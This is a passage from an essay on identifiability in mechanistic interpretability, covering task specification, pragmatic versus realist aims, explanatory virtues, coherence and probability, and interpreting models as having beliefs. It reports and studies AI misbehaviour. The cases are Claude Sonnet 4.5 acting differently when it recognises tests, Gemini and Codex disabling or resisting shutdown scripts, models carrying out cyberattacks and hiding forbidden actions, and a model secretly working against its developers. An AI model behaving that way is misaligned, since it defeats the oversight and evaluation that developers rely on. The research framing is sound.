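The network never gets into that state by itself. Someone who only wants to know how it handles real inputs may reasonably call the result irrelevant, while someone who plans to edit the network needs it. The same is true of the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues described, because it too becomes active only when a researcher puts the network into an unusual state. In such cases people disagree about what they want explained, which measurements can't settle.

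### Fixing the questions, the candidates and the error

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux's group proposes that researchers state what they want explained as part of the method. Each task then has three ingredients: a distribution *μ* over causal questions about the model, a class *E* of allowed explanations, and a measure *D* of how wrong an answer is. For a question *q*, write *q*(*C*) for the true answer, where *C* is the model together with the inputs of interest, and *S*ₑ(*q*) for the answer that explanation *e* predicts. The expected error of the explanation is

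*L*(*e*) = E[*D*(*q*(*C*), *S*ₑ(*q*))]

where the average is over questions drawn from *μ*. The best explanation is the member of *E* with the lowest expected error. If exactly one has the lowest error, apart from differences that everyone agrees to ignore, the task is identifiable.

Changing the questions is the most natural way to break a tie. In the doctor example, suppose the neuron really detects men. If every question is about a male doctor, both explanations have an error of 0. If a tenth of the questions are about women doctors, "detects doctors" will be wrong about those, and its error rises to 0.1. But a wider range of questions requires more experiments, and some of them may concern situations that nobody cares about.

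Whether only one explanation passes also depends on which explanations are allowed. Using three levels to describe the XOR neuron would remove the choice between thresholds, and limiting the complexity of mappings excludes those that Sutter and colleagues used to align an algorithm with random networks. But it is easy to get a unique answer by allowing too few candidates. If "detects doctors" is the only candidate, it will be chosen whether or not it is true. Preferring the explanation with the fewest parts is another restriction, but Méloux and colleagues found that it couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments. The next section considers whether simplicity is a reason to believe an explanation at all.

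The error measure can also determine whether two explanations score the same, although the paper discusses this less. Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.90, one circuit gives it 0.88, and another gives it 0.55. If *D* only measures whether the circuit and the model rank the same name higher, both circuits have an error of 0. If *D* is the difference in probability, their errors are 0.02 and 0.35. A finer measure isn't always better, because it will also rank one circuit above another when their errors are 0.020 and 0.021, and the next sample of sentences could easily reverse that order.

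For this reason, the group wants researchers to report how uncertain they are about an explanation. One way is to assign each possible explanation a probability and update it after every experiment. If two explanations predict the same results, experiments can't make one more probable relative to the other, and an honest researcher will report both. Researchers can also use the same calculation to choose the next experiment, by picking the one for which the remaining explanations' predictions differ most.

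The framework also distinguishes measuring an intervention's effect from locating a mechanism. When a researcher patches an attention head and measures the change in the output, the size of that change has one right answer because the model and the intervention are fully specified. Whether the mechanism is located in that head may have no unique answer, since another route through the network might have been enough to produce the behaviour.

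*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (ICLR 2026) aims to determine whether two models share an interpretation without first writing that interpretation down. Its guiding principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if all the ways of implementing them are equivalent. A criterion like this might reduce a list of thousands of explanations to a much shorter list of real alternatives, although someone would still have to choose among them.

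### Whether there is an explanation to find

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. If so, researchers can ask how well a proposed explanation fits the one in the model, whatever its intended use. This position is a form of realism, the view that science aims to describe what is really there.

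The XOR experiment is awkward for realists, because they have to say which of the many explanations the network contains. They have some good replies. Several circuits may all be present, since networks are often redundant. The two labels for the three-level neuron are both rough versions of one more exact description. In the work on rearrangements, the search for what the network was really doing led to a better account than either of the originals. But realists still lack a way to test whether they have found the explanation and can stop looking.

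*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes its position as pragmatic. It denies that a network has a single correct explanation, because people have different purposes. But once someone has fixed the questions, the candidate explanations and the error measure, it treats the best explanation as a matter of fact about the network. This division seems sensible because it gives the realist an objective answer and makes whoever chose the questions responsible for that choice.

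Many researchers at AI companies have moved further from realism, mostly for practical reasons. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team now picks a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, finds a proxy task that stands in for it on current models, and tries the simplest methods first. It recommends setting a time limit on open-ended exploration (the team aims for two weeks, but says the ideal length varies) and dropping a project that hasn't produced anything testable. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper, likewise asks for findings that support concrete decisions.

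The team's experience with sparse autoencoders explains much of this change. The team spent a large part of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given score meant for understanding a model. The team learned more from specific tasks. For example, it had expected probes built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

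A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team's long-term aim had been to understand models' mechanisms fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes models at other levels of detail. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Another is the need to find out why AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

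### Whether usefulness can replace faithfulness

Two incompatible explanations of why a probe works could sometimes be equally good for a company's purposes. If the company wants the probe to flag dangerous requests, it can check the flags against requests that people have already sorted. The probe might respond to something quite unlike danger, but that won't matter as long as it stays accurate on the requests it will be used on.

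Google DeepMind introduces its approach with a less straightforward case. In Anthropic's usual tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour had dropped to zero, but the model often recognised that it was being tested and behaved accordingly. Researchers tried to suppress this awareness with a steering vector, a direction that is added to or subtracted from a model's activations as it runs. They made the vector by comparing the activations for a pair of prompts. When they subtracted it, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind describes the researchers' understanding of the model as highly incomplete, and takes the case as evidence that partial understanding can be enough.

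But at least two explanations fit the result. Subtracting the vector may have removed the model's awareness of the test and exposed how it would really behave. Or the vector may have contained something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused bad behaviour that would never have happened otherwise. The Google DeepMind team raises this second possibility in a footnote, but doubts that it applies here. If the first explanation is right, the zero was misleading and the model needs more work, but if the second is right, the 8% is misleading. The measurement is therefore useful only if someone knows which explanation is true.

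In the same post, several other steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test but, unlike the chosen vector, did not lead it to attempt blackmail. All of these vectors suppressed mentions of testing, but they support different conclusions about how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. Picking the vector that produces the most blackmail would be circular. A better check would be to subtract each vector in conversations that the model already takes to be real. The model has no test awareness to suppress there, so any rise in bad behaviour would have to come from something else in the vector.

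Predictions can sometimes separate rival explanations without access to a model's internals. The Google DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model might have been trying to preserve itself, but its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two instructions it could not both follow. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. A model trying to protect itself should have resisted at least sometimes, so this is decent evidence for confusion. The result doesn't hold for every model, as another group found that some versions of OpenAI's Codex occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

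The investigations that Lindsey describes need this kind of answer too. They often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the situation led to its decision. Suppose a model attacked a real company's server. It may have thought the server was part of an exercise, or it may have known the server was real and not cared. Both explanations fit the log of what it did, but the remedies differ. An investigator who settled for a useful story could not tell which remedy to use, so even this practical goal requires finding out what actually produced the behaviour.

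Proxy tasks can go wrong in a similar way. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss a model that deceived people more carefully. On that test, it would be indistinguishable from a detector that recognised deception itself. This is non-identifiability again, and the remedy is the same as before, to find cases where the two detectors would give different results. The team tells researchers to keep asking how a proxy might differ from the real goal.

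In practice, the pragmatists ask for more than results. Google DeepMind accepts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, and praises an exercise in which researchers had to discover a goal that others had secretly trained into a model. A realist could endorse both tests. The two sides still disagree, mostly about whether to aim for a complete account of a network or to stop once a particular question is answered.

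### The case for ambitious reverse engineering

Stopping early is riskier when nobody knows what the next question will be. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one original hope for reverse engineering was to anticipate problems in models that nobody had built yet. People can only make a proxy task from behaviour that someone has already seen or imagined, but a sufficiently complete explanation might reveal a mechanism that has never been active in a test.

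Leo Gao of OpenAI makes a related argument in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He thinks understanding a model's mechanisms is most valuable when its outward behaviour fits more than one hypothesis. For instance, a model that is secretly working against its developers may behave exactly like an honest one for as long as that serves its goals. Tests of usefulness can easily fail to distinguish the two, though this is probably the most important distinction to make.

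Curiosity-driven research can also be defended on general grounds. A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post doubted that anyone can say in advance how a major discovery will be useful, and asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin being held to plans that had to produce results within ten years. The post concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but argues that most interpretability researchers already prefer that kind of work, so the next person to join the field will probably do more good elsewhere. This argument is about how to divide researchers between kinds of work, and it could be right even if complete explanations exist.

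The strongest practical objection to the ambitious programme has been its lack of progress. Google DeepMind's list of obstacles includes the persistent reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders and the way networks compensate when researchers remove a part. Cammarata argues that researchers can avoid the first obstacle by studying a network's own neurons, which leaves nothing to reconstruct. When he and his colleagues first studied the image model InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He now reports that ordinary improvements in architecture, with the same model size and training data, make 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

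testingthewaters cites a result on language models from related work by Tigges and colleagues, who switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in models that send each token through only some of their components. The models' prediction error rose by just 2.9%. If so few neurons matter at any one time, an explanation has much less to cover. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these methods would work on those companies' models, whose designs are secret.

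The second obstacle remains because networks can compensate for missing parts however readable their neurons are. Readable neurons don't guarantee a unique explanation either. Every neuron in the small XOR circuit was easy to read, but several had two easy readings. A language model offers more chances to tell such readings apart, because it has an unlimited supply of inputs and XOR has only four. Two readings that no input could distinguish in the small network might predict different behaviour on some sentence in a large one, but someone would have to think of testing that sentence.

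## Simplicity, unification and coherence as grounds for belief

Until someone thinks of a test sentence that can decide between the surviving readings, researchers have to choose in some other way. They usually pick the reading that is simpler, covers more cases or fits better with what they already believe. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Peter Lipton (2000) gives the example of an astronomer who infers that a star is moving away because that would best explain why its light is redder than it should be.

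### Lovely and likely explanations

The "best" explanation could be the likeliest, meaning the one that is most probably true, or the loveliest, meaning the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. Lipton illustrates the difference with the old joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power", an explanation that is very likely but not at all lovely. A similar example from interpretability is "The neuron helps to produce *el* because it promotes masculine forms", which is almost certainly right but leaves open whether the neuron detects doctors or men.

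Advice to infer the likeliest explanation is unhelpful, because the hard part is working out which one that is. Lipton therefore takes inference to the best explanation to mean inferring the "loveliest" explanation, the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. On his account, scientists judge an explanation more likely to be correct if it covers many phenomena, predicts them precisely, describes a mechanism, unifies things that seemed unrelated or simplifies the overall picture. This plausibly describes what scientists do, but it is much harder to show that they are right to do it. Lipton admits that it is unclear why lovelier explanations should be more likely to be true, and replies only that every other way of reasoning beyond the evidence is equally hard to justify.

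The doubt seems more serious for neural networks. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors, and nothing in that process rewards a mechanism for being easy to understand. For instance, the simplest account of how GPT-2 picks the right name leaves out the backup heads, so it wrongly predicts what happens when the name mover heads are missing.

Lipton adds that one should infer the best of the available competing explanations only if it is good enough. If the translation model in the doctor example simply uses the masculine by default, both of the original readings are wrong, including the lovelier one.

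Separately from his list of qualities, Lipton considers how well an explanation accounts for a contrast, which is connected fairly directly with truth. People often want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and a good answer identifies what made the difference. The nineteenth-century doctor Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that almost all the cases of childbed fever in his hospital came from one of its two maternity wards. That ruled out every explanation that applied equally to both wards. Medical students were going straight from autopsies to examine women in the first ward only, and when Semmelweis made them disinfect their hands, that ward's excess of cases disappeared. His explanation was lovelier than its rivals because it accounted for the difference between the wards, and the same difference allowed him to test it. Explanations of a translation model's behaviour can be tested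 in the same way, by comparing its output for two sentences that differ only in "he" and "she".

### Deciding by coherence

The philosopher Paul Thagard developed a way for a computer to calculate how well a claim fits with everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out his seven principles. Coherence is mutual, and a hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains. Hypotheses that jointly explain something also cohere with one another, but less strongly when the explanation needs more of them. Similar hypotheses that explain similar evidence cohere too. Contradictory claims are incoherent with each other, and so are unconnected explanations of the same fact. Reports of observations have some acceptability of their own, and otherwise a claim is acceptable to the extent that it coheres with the rest.

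To apply the principles, one sorts the claims into accepted and rejected so as to satisfy as many of these links as possible. Accepting both or rejecting both of two claims that cohere satisfies their link, while accepting only one of two claims that clash satisfies theirs.

Suppose the neuron in the doctor example is active for male doctors and inactive for female doctors. The "men" reading explains both observations. The "doctors" reading explains the first, contradicts the second, and competes with the "men" reading, which makes five links. Accepting both observations and "men" while rejecting "doctors" satisfies four of them. But a researcher attached to "doctors" can accept it and the first observation, reject "men", and dismiss the second observation as a mistake. This also satisfies four links, because the link between "men" and the second observation counts as satisfied when both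 are rejected.

Only the principle that observations have some acceptability of their own breaks the tie. Without it, coherence would let people keep a favourite explanation by throwing out the result that refutes it. Most philosophers who defend coherence give experience a special role for this sort of reason. (Coherence among one subject's own beliefs matters in a different way to theories of interpretation, which the next section covers.)

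### Formulas for the virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect the qualities that several philosophical traditions recommend in an explanation and give formulas for most of them. They hold that, other things being equal, an explanation with more of these "explanatory virtues" is more likely to be correct.

Accuracy is the probability P(*x*|*E*) that explanation *E* gives to the observations *x*. Its logarithm splits into two parts:

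log P(*x*|*E*) = Σ log P(*xᵢ*|*E*) + CoEx(*E*)

The sum, descriptiveness, measures how well *E* predicts each observation separately. The remainder, co-explanation, measures what *E* gains by connecting the observations.

Suppose a researcher tests whether a neuron responds to each of two sentences, and it responds to both. One explanation treats the responses as independent coin tosses, so it gives this result a probability of 0.25. Another also gives each response a probability of 0.5, but implies that the neuron responds to both sentences or neither, so it gives the same result a probability of 0.5. In base-2 logarithms, the second explanation's accuracy is −1 and its descriptiveness is −2, so its co-explanation is one bit. The first explanation's co-explanation is zero.

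A third explanation might imply that the neuron is certain to respond to both sentences. Its accuracy is perfect, but its co-explanation is zero because connecting the two responses cannot make them any more probable. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of an explanation depends on its accuracy and on how probable it was beforehand, regardless of how the accuracy divides between the two parts. Co-explanation is already part of accuracy, so treating it as a further reason for belief counts the same evidence twice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves repeat a warning that conspiracy theories do abnormally well on both parts, since they account for every odd detail and connect them all.

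Unification is the same quantity averaged over the results that might occur, so it doesn't depend on the data actually observed. The explanation that the answers always agree rules out half the possible results, which makes it riskier than the coin-toss explanation. If the results still fit it, that is a good reason to believe it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define fruitfulness, the probability an explanation gives to data nobody had when it was proposed. The tests of neuron labels used this standard.

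Conspiracy theories lack simplicity, which can be measured in several ways. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation mentions. Conciseness is the number of bits needed to write it down, given what the reader already knows. A third measure is the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Picking one feature from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, while picking one from a dictionary of a million takes about 20. If three features from the small dictionary describe an activation as well as two from the large one, the explanation from the large dictionary is more parsimonious, but the one from the small dictionary is more concise, at about 30 bits rather than 40 (ignoring the bits needed to record how active each feature is). Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that switching from parsimony to conciseness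 provided a principled way to choose the size of an autoencoder's dictionary, among other benefits.

Their example from astronomy slightly overstates the case for simplicity. They contrast Ptolemy's epicycles with a Copernican system in which planets follow ellipses, but the ellipses were Kepler's. Copernicus used circles and still needed epicycles, so his system's advantage in simplicity was less clear at the time than it seems in hindsight.

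The last important virtue comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who wants explanations to be hard to vary. The Greeks blamed winter on the goddess Demeter's grief at her daughter's yearly visit to Hades. Any other goddess and any other grief would have predicted the same winter, whereas the tilt of the Earth's axis can't be changed without changing the predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise

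log P(*x*|*E*) − *k*(*E*)

where *k* measures its complexity. Suppose a neuron labelled "doctors" is silent on one sentence about a doctor, and a researcher changes the label to "doctors, except near the word 'stethoscope'". If the exception makes the data eight times more probable, the first term rises by three bits. If stating the exception takes ten bits, the total falls by seven and the change is a bad one. If the same exception accounts for ten silent sentences, the gain is 30 bits and the original label was the one that needed changing.

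If each extra bit of complexity halves an explanation's prior probability, this formula gives the logarithm of its posterior probability, up to a constant. Simplicity is then evidence of truth, but only because of the assumption about priors, which the formula doesn't justify. The condition also covers only small edits. "Detects doctors" and "detects men" are equally short and fit the original data equally well, and each could be hard to vary.

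### Rating four methods

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate interpretability methods by how far they take each virtue into account. The crudest method they consider sorts inputs or activations into clusters and uses a typical member to represent each cluster. The resulting explanation is testable, and fewer clusters make it simpler, but it describes no causal steps and may fail on unusual inputs.

They find that researchers train sparse autoencoders to be accurate and simple, and test them on new data. The same dictionary has to explain every activation in a layer, which gives some co-explanation. But the explanations may be easy to vary. Some features help reconstruct the activations while hardly affecting the model's output, and researchers can always enlarge the dictionary without much justification.

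Circuit analysis produces falsifiable causal claims, but its explanations are poorly unified. Researchers typically study one circuit at a time, and few general laws predict which circuits a network will contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how beetles evolved. They mention induction heads, which a model appears to reuse across many tasks, as a sign that explanations could share parts.

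They find compact proofs the most promising approach. This method, from the work on rearrangements, turned an explanation into a guarantee about a network's accuracy. Jaburi helped to develop it, but they give good reasons for favouring it.

### Length and tightness in a compact proof

Running a network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this is the longest sensible proof. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. A proof based on an explanation falls between the two, and is usually shorter than checking every input but gives a looser guarantee.

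A hypothetical network takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, each from 1 to 100, and answers "yes" if its final score is positive. There are 10,000 possible pairs. A researcher explains the score as almost entirely the sum of two quantities, one that depends on *a* and one that depends on *b*. She calculates the 100 possible values of each quantity and proves from the weights that everything else in the network can change the score by at most 0.1. Whenever the sum is more than 0.1 or less than −0.1, she knows the network's answer without running it. If this settles 9,400 pairs and the network is right on all of them, she can guarantee 94% accuracy. The true figure may be 99%, but she has to treat the other 600 pairs as possible errors. She could then run the network on those 600 pairs, which would make the guarantee exact but the proof longer.

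If her explanation were wrong, and the rest of the network could change the score by 5, she would settle few pairs or none, and her guarantee would be useless but still true. In this respect a compact proof is safer than most of the tests in earlier sections, which a bad explanation can pass. However, the guarantee is about how often the network is right, and different explanations might support equally good proofs. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

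### When a more coherent story is less probable

In 1994 the philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent often makes it less likely to be true. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, retells their detective story. A detective has strong evidence that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder, except that a credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time. Then the detective learns that Dunnit has an identical twin. The story now hangs together much better, but it contains an extra claim, and

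P(*A* and *B* and *C*) ≤ P(*A* and *B*)

whatever the claims are. Interpretability researchers make the detective's move whenever they explain a failed ablation by adding a backup component.

Merricks (1995) accepted the proof in *On Behalf of the Coherentist* but focused on how coherence affects individual beliefs. That seems the better question for a detective, since finding the twin makes it more probable that Dunnit did it.

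A second reply is that the comparison leaves out the evidence. The detective has reports of these claims, so the relevant probability is that of the claims given the reports. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Jane says that Tweety is a bird, Carl says that Tweety can't fly, and Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 49% of the animals Tweety might be are birds that fly, 49% are flightless and not birds, and 1% are neither birds nor flightless. The last 1% are flightless birds, and four fifths of those are penguins. Each source is ten times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false. After Jane's and Carl's reports, the chance that both are right is about 9%. After Rick's report, the chance that all three are right is about 44%, even though the three claims together were less probable than the first two before any reports.

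### When agreement raises probability

Rick's report helps because it meets two conditions. It is credible on its own, meaning he is more likely to make it if it is true. It is also independent of the other reports, meaning he responds only to the fact he is reporting and not to anything else Jane or Carl said or saw.

If several sources report the same claim and meet both conditions, each report makes the claim more probable. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and each source is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. Each report triples the odds, so the probability rises from 10% to 25%, then 50%, then 75%. If the second source merely copies the first, the probability stays at 25%. If each source is as likely to make the report when the claim is false as when it is true, the probability stays at 10% however many sources agree. The philosopher Laurence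 BonJour had held that agreement among independent witnesses could create credibility even if none of them had any alone, but Olsson proved that it cannot when independence is defined in this way.

One might still hope that, when both conditions hold, more coherence always means a higher probability. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, show that no way of ranking sets of claims by coherence can deliver this. Let *aᵢ* be the chance, before any reports, that exactly *i* of the *n* claims are false. Let *x* be the probability that a source reports a claim if it is false, divided by the probability that it does so if it is true. The probability that every claim is true, given the reports, is then

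*a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *aₙxⁿ*)

and the reliability of the sources is 1 − *x*. They compare two sets of three claims.

| | Chance that 0, 1, 2 or 3 claims are false | All true, reliability 0.9 | All true, reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.05, 0.30, 0.10, 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second set | 0.05, 0.20, 0.70, 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

When sources are reliable, the main danger is a single mistake, which is more likely in the first set. When sources are poor, two mistakes at once become a serious possibility, and that is much more likely in the second set. Both sets start with the same 5% chance of being entirely true, but whichever one someone calls more coherent will be the less probable one at some level of reliability. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann therefore give up on a complete ranking. They call one set at least as coherent as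 another only if it does at least as well on their measure of the boost to confidence at every level of reliability.

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler case, in which two witnesses say exactly the same thing. Each witness is either perfectly reliable, with probability *r*, or a guesser whose reports have no connection with the truth. If the claim has a probability of *h* beforehand, its probability after both reports is

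(*h* + *r*(1 − *h*))² / (*h* + *r*²(1 − *h*))

Let *r* be the probability that a source is reliable rather than guessing. When *r* is 0.1, two matching reports raise the probability of one claim from 0.5 to 0.60, and that of a more surprising claim from 0.1 to 0.33. When *r* is 0.5, the first claim rises to 0.90 and the second to 0.93. Two guessers are unlikely to choose the same surprising claim, so agreement on it suggests that the sources are reliable, and this can outweigh the claim's lower starting probability. A measure that gives the two cases different degrees of coherence will therefore be wrong at some level of reliability.

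These proofs show that greater coherence doesn't always mean higher probability, but it may do so most of the time. The encyclopedia cites computer simulations in which higher coherence usually came with higher probability, for almost every serious measure of coherence. Philosophers disagree about whether Thagard's explanatory coherence avoids the problem. Olsson thinks it is unlikely to, while Ted Poston argues that at least the result against BonJour is an artefact of using probability theory. The dependence on reliability is already a practical problem for interpretability, because nobody knows how reliable most of the methods are.

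### Agreement between interpretability methods

Interpretability research breaks the independence condition more often than any other. Bovens and Hartmann describe two ways witnesses can fail to be independent. In a murder case, one source reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but they are weak evidence if the sources agreed on the story beforehand, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest.

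People who interpret a neuron from the same dataset may agree only because they have seen the same limited evidence. If five people had read the Quora questions that most activated BERT's neuron 221, all five might have written "song titles", and a language model given the same questions would probably have agreed. Their agreement would show that the pattern in those questions was obvious, but it would be weak evidence about the neuron, which seemed to respond to something else on Wikipedia.

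A shared labeller has much the same effect. If one language model writes the descriptions for two different autoencoders, similar descriptions may reflect how that model tends to write. Methods can also share an assumption or a component. Probes and distributed alignment search often both assume that a concept lies along a straight direction, so both could miss the same curved representation. One of the two saliency methods that ignored the network's weights included the other as a component.

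The doctor example is the extreme case because every sentence in the data is about a male doctor. A probe, an autoencoder and a set of highlighted words would therefore give the same results whether the neuron detects doctors or men. Combining the results doesn't help, because none of them distinguishes between the two explanations.

### Evidence from training history

Researchers seldom use records of how a model developed as evidence when they explain its behaviour. Naomi Saphra argues for using them in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). Her title refers to explanations based only on the finished model, much as people once explained animals without considering evolution. For centuries, Europeans thought that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being hospitable. The evolution of the cuckoo's behaviour suggests that the bird is being tricked.

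Saphra suggests that some features of a trained network could also be vestigial, like the human tailbone: useful early in training but no longer. Others may be side effects that never had a use. Either kind could be easy to interpret and fit into a coherent story about what the finished model does.

Her example is the claim that language models represent grammatical structure because words close together in a sentence's grammar have similar activations. Those words also tend to occur together, as in "football match", so frequency alone might explain the similarity. The two explanations are hard to tell apart by studying only the finished model. Studies of training give some support to the grammatical one, since models learn short-range patterns first and then pick up longer ones more easily when they can build them from familiar short phrases.

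Saphra's own research needed the same check. Her co-authors had found that text classifiers trained from different random starting points fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that training could trap a model in one cluster, but the worse cluster might have been just an earlier stage that every model would leave. In copies saved during training, the models most central to either cluster became more firmly attached to it over time, which showed that training could trap some models, although others did move to the better cluster.

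This evidence is more independent than a second look at the finished model, because an explanation written to fit the final activations could easily have conflicted with the earlier ones. It isn't fully independent, since a researcher who ran the male-doctor sentences through twenty saved copies would get twenty results with the same flaw. Saphra also accepts that causal claims still require interventions, and that some simple claims don't need the history. She thinks the check takes very little effort for models such as Pythia, whose developers have published copies from throughout training.

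Training history also counts against one result from the section on causal tests. Someone who applied the flexible mapping only to the finished version of the largest Pythia model would have seen a near-perfect score and a model that could do the task. But the score was just as high on copies saved earlier in training, before the model had learned the task.

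## Interpreting a model as having beliefs and goals

Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper instead of an umbrella. The model may want to keep the person dry and believe that newspapers work better, or it may know that umbrellas work better and want the person to get wet. A false belief and a bad goal can therefore produce the same behaviour. Investigators have this problem when they ask whether a model knew it was attacking a real server.

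Explanations of this kind pair a belief with a desire. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, someone flips a switch because they want the light on and believe that the switch controls it. Davidson, an American philosopher, argued in 1963 that such a pair explains an action only if it caused the action. People often have several good reasons to do something but act on just one, and only causation distinguishes that reason from the others. An explanation that cites one of the others may be plausible, but it isn't faithful.

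Davidson also pointed out that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. Someone who flips a light switch may alert a prowler in the garden without meaning to. Similarly, if a model destroys evidence by deleting a log file to free up disk space, it doesn't follow that the model wanted to destroy evidence.

### Starting from nothing

In his 1960 book *Word and Object*, W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", since wherever one is present, so is the other. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything a speaker does, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

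Davidson's "radical interpretation" aims more widely, to work out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together, still from behaviour alone. In one of his examples, a ketch sails past and your companion calls it a handsome yawl (a different kind of two-masted boat). She may have misidentified the boat, or she may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. You could infer either her belief or her meaning if you knew the other, but you know neither.

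Davidson started from the fact that an interpreter can often tell that a speaker holds a sentence true without knowing what it means. If German speakers accept "Es regnet" when it is raining around them and reject it otherwise, the sentence is probably true if and only if it is raining. The interpreter collects many such cases and builds a theory that derives each sentence's truth conditions from its words.

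An interpretation that gets a sentence's truth value right can still get its meaning wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, but because grass is green, it is equally correct that the sentence is true if and only if grass is green. Davidson replied that the theory has to work for every sentence containing the same words. If "Schnee" meant grass, people who point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee" would be wrong. As in the doctor example, the remedy is to find a case where the two readings give different results.

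David Lewis, replying to Davidson in 1974, gave the interpreter much more information. In Lewis's version, as Chalmers (2025) describes it in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of his brain, and have to work out what he believes, desires and means. Lewis admitted that no one could face this task in real life.

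Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a strategy for predicting behaviour. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, we can assume that a chess program wants to win and predict that it will take an undefended queen, without knowing anything about its code. For Dennett, a system that this strategy reliably predicts really does have beliefs, even if no part of it corresponds to any particular belief. To tell whether a model is mistaken about umbrellas or wants the person wet, an investigator using his account would look for situations in which the two explanations predict different advice. This helps less when the model's behaviour fits both explanations in every situation anyone has tried.

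### Why Davidson thought charity unavoidable

All these approaches rely on some form of the principle of charity. In Quine's version, quoted on a Lander University page about the principle, a translation that has people saying startlingly false things is probably wrong. Davidson extended this into a general assumption that speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right about the world around them.

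He came to think "charity" was the wrong word, because the principle is a condition for understanding anyone at all, not a form of kindness. Without it, a person who says "Es regnet" in the rain might mean that the weather is dry and always be wrong about it. Any sentence could then mean anything, provided the speaker's beliefs were strange enough.

Even a mistake requires a background of true beliefs. We say some ancient people believed the earth was flat. But if they didn't also believe they were standing on it, or that the sun shone on it, it would be hard to say their belief was about the earth.

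Scholars who interpret texts call a related difficulty the hermeneutic circle. A reader understands each part of a text in light of the whole, but can only understand the whole through its parts. Suppose a model's transcript contains the line "I need to finish this before they notice". The line is sinister if the model is hiding an error but harmless if it is planning a surprise party. The reader has to decide which it is from other lines, which may be just as ambiguous. Going back and forth between the parts and the whole usually produces a stable reading, but a reader who starts out suspicious may settle on a different one from a reader who doesn't.

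The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared judges to novelists who take turns writing the chapters of one book. Each novelist's reading has to fit the existing chapters well enough to count as an interpretation of that book and not the invention of another. Among the readings that fit, Dworkin favoured the one that shows the material in its best light. The requirement of fit is a useful minimum for AI too, since an account of a transcript that ignores half its lines isn't an account of that transcript. The second requirement doesn't carry over, because a judge may have good reason to make the law look as just as possible, but an investigator has no reason to make a model look good.

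### Making the subject resemble the interpreter

According to Lepore's *Conceptual schemes* (1998), Davidson's method of charitable interpretation forces any successful interpreter to conclude that the speaker's beliefs are largely true and largely like the interpreter's own. So if someone uses the method on a model and reports that it sees the world much as we do, they are repeating an assumption of the method rather than reporting a finding. This mistake is especially easy to make with language models because they learned to write from human text.

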